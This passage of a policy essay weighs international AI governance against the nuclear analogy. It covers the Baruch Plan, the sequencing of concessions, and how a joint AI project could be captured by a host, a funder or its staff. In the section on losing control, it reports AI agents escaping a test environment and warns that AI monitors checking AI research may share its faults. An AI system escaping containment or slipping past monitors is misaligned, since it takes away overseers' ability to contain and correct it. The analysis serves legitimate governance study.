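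An AI agreement could easily stall over the order of concessions too. If the United States first moved its chips and best models to a joint laboratory, it would lose its lead before it knew whether China had secret data centres. If inspectors searched China first, the United States could learn where China's data centres were and then leave the agreement. Smaller steps taken at the same time would reduce the danger to each side, but the two governments would still have to agree on how many chips the United States should move for each site China opens to inspectors.

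ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* takes the Baruch Plan's failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) tentatively suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with much weaker powers than the plan proposed, lends this some support. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), most researchers draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan, though some have revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea.

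### Where the comparison fails

Many of the differences that Zaidi and Dafoe list make AI harder to control internationally than nuclear technology. Governments owned nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies develop AI and sell it around the world. Nuclear tests are easier to detect than training runs. The delegates of 1946 had also seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, whereas the case for fearing a superintelligence still depends partly on theory.

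Additional nuclear weapons are also worth much less once a country has enough to retaliate after a surprise attack, so two countries with unequal arsenals can both feel fairly secure. Nobody has identified a similar point for AI, so a small advantage might continue to matter.

Other differences favour cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other, and Zaidi and Dafoe consider their relations much closer to zero-sum than relations between today's great powers. The United States would also have had to surrender a weapon it had already used, whereas no country has a superintelligence to surrender. Giving up a lead of a few months in published models is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a monopoly. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how negotiations go wrong than of how likely they are to succeed.

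### Capture from inside

Suppose governments did create a joint project. One member, or a small group within the project, could still gain control of it.

The host country could seize the facility most easily, because its police could enter the building. A small neutral host would be less tempted to do this than a superpower, but less able to keep a superpower out. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan proposed spreading reactors among several countries, so that each would have a share if the international authority collapsed.

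That solution would work less well for AI, because a country that copied a model's weights would have the whole model, while a country that seized a reactor would gain only that reactor. Spreading copies among several hosts would prevent a monopoly after a collapse, but it would leave several rivals with a system close to superintelligence and strong reasons to hurry.

A dominant funder could put pressure on a joint project from outside. If the project depended on American chips at first, the US government could threaten to withhold the next delivery unless the project followed its wishes. Private money would create a similar problem. One reader of *A Narrow Path* suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions. This might win over the industry, but the laboratory would then have investors who wanted results.

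The staff would know more than the governments that employed them. Strict secrecy makes this worse, because the rules that protect a model from theft also prevent most members from seeing what the researchers are doing. Secrets might leak anyway. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, although Hausenloy and colleagues point out that it employed about 130,000 people and stayed hidden for years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes Toby Ord's argument that the key ideas of an AI project would leak to rivals even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb.

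Finally, the researchers could lose control to the AI itself. In a recursion, AI systems would do most of the research, and the overseers would probably need other AI systems to check it. If the checking systems had the same faults, they might not find any problems. Disconnecting the computers from the internet would help, but OpenAI agents far less capable than a superintelligence escaped from a test environment in 2026. Under a global monopoly, nobody outside it would have a comparable system that could help detect or contain the failure.

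*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes combining a central organisation with MAIM to prevent capture. The organisation and every participating country would have the means to monitor dangerous AI development and halt it. This would stop a host or director from taking over quietly, but any member could threaten to halt the project to extract concessions. If 20 countries each had a 1 per cent chance of halting it needlessly in a given year, the chance of at least one needless halt would be 18 per cent. That risk may be acceptable, since an unnecessary pause would do much less harm than a takeover. The threat of a halt would be a deterrent only if the countries could see enough of the work to know when to act, which is difficult to combine with MAGIC's secrecy.

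### A joint monopoly compared with a national one

Even a project open to capture may be safer than the alternative. The illustrative model gave a national leader a 37 per cent chance of disaster, including a 10 per cent chance of losing control. Suppose a joint project is just as likely to lose control, and that the host, the funder and the staff each have a 7 per cent chance of capturing and abusing it. The chance of abuse is then 1 − 0.93^3, or about 0.20, and the total risk is

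0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28.

The joint project is safer unless the chance of each kind of capture exceeds about 11 per cent. It would also give rivals less reason to start a war. But if the chance of losing control is 0.60 for both, sharing control only reduces the risk from 0.72 for the national leader to 0.68 for the joint project.

This comparison assumes that governments can create the joint project. Finke notes that such a project could become powerful relative to any one member, which makes it unusual for a state to want one. If the treaty required a particular country's participation before the restrictions could end, that country could keep them in force by staying out. Its government might stay out because it preferred a permanent halt, or threaten to stay out to get better terms.

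Members could reduce the danger by limiting what the project may build. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would allow very high-risk AI only in the joint laboratory, and would forbid AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until safety measures are sufficient. A laboratory under that rule could study advanced systems for years without permission to build a superintelligence. Its staff would probably be the first to believe they were ready to build one, so people whose careers and budgets do not depend on the decision should make it.
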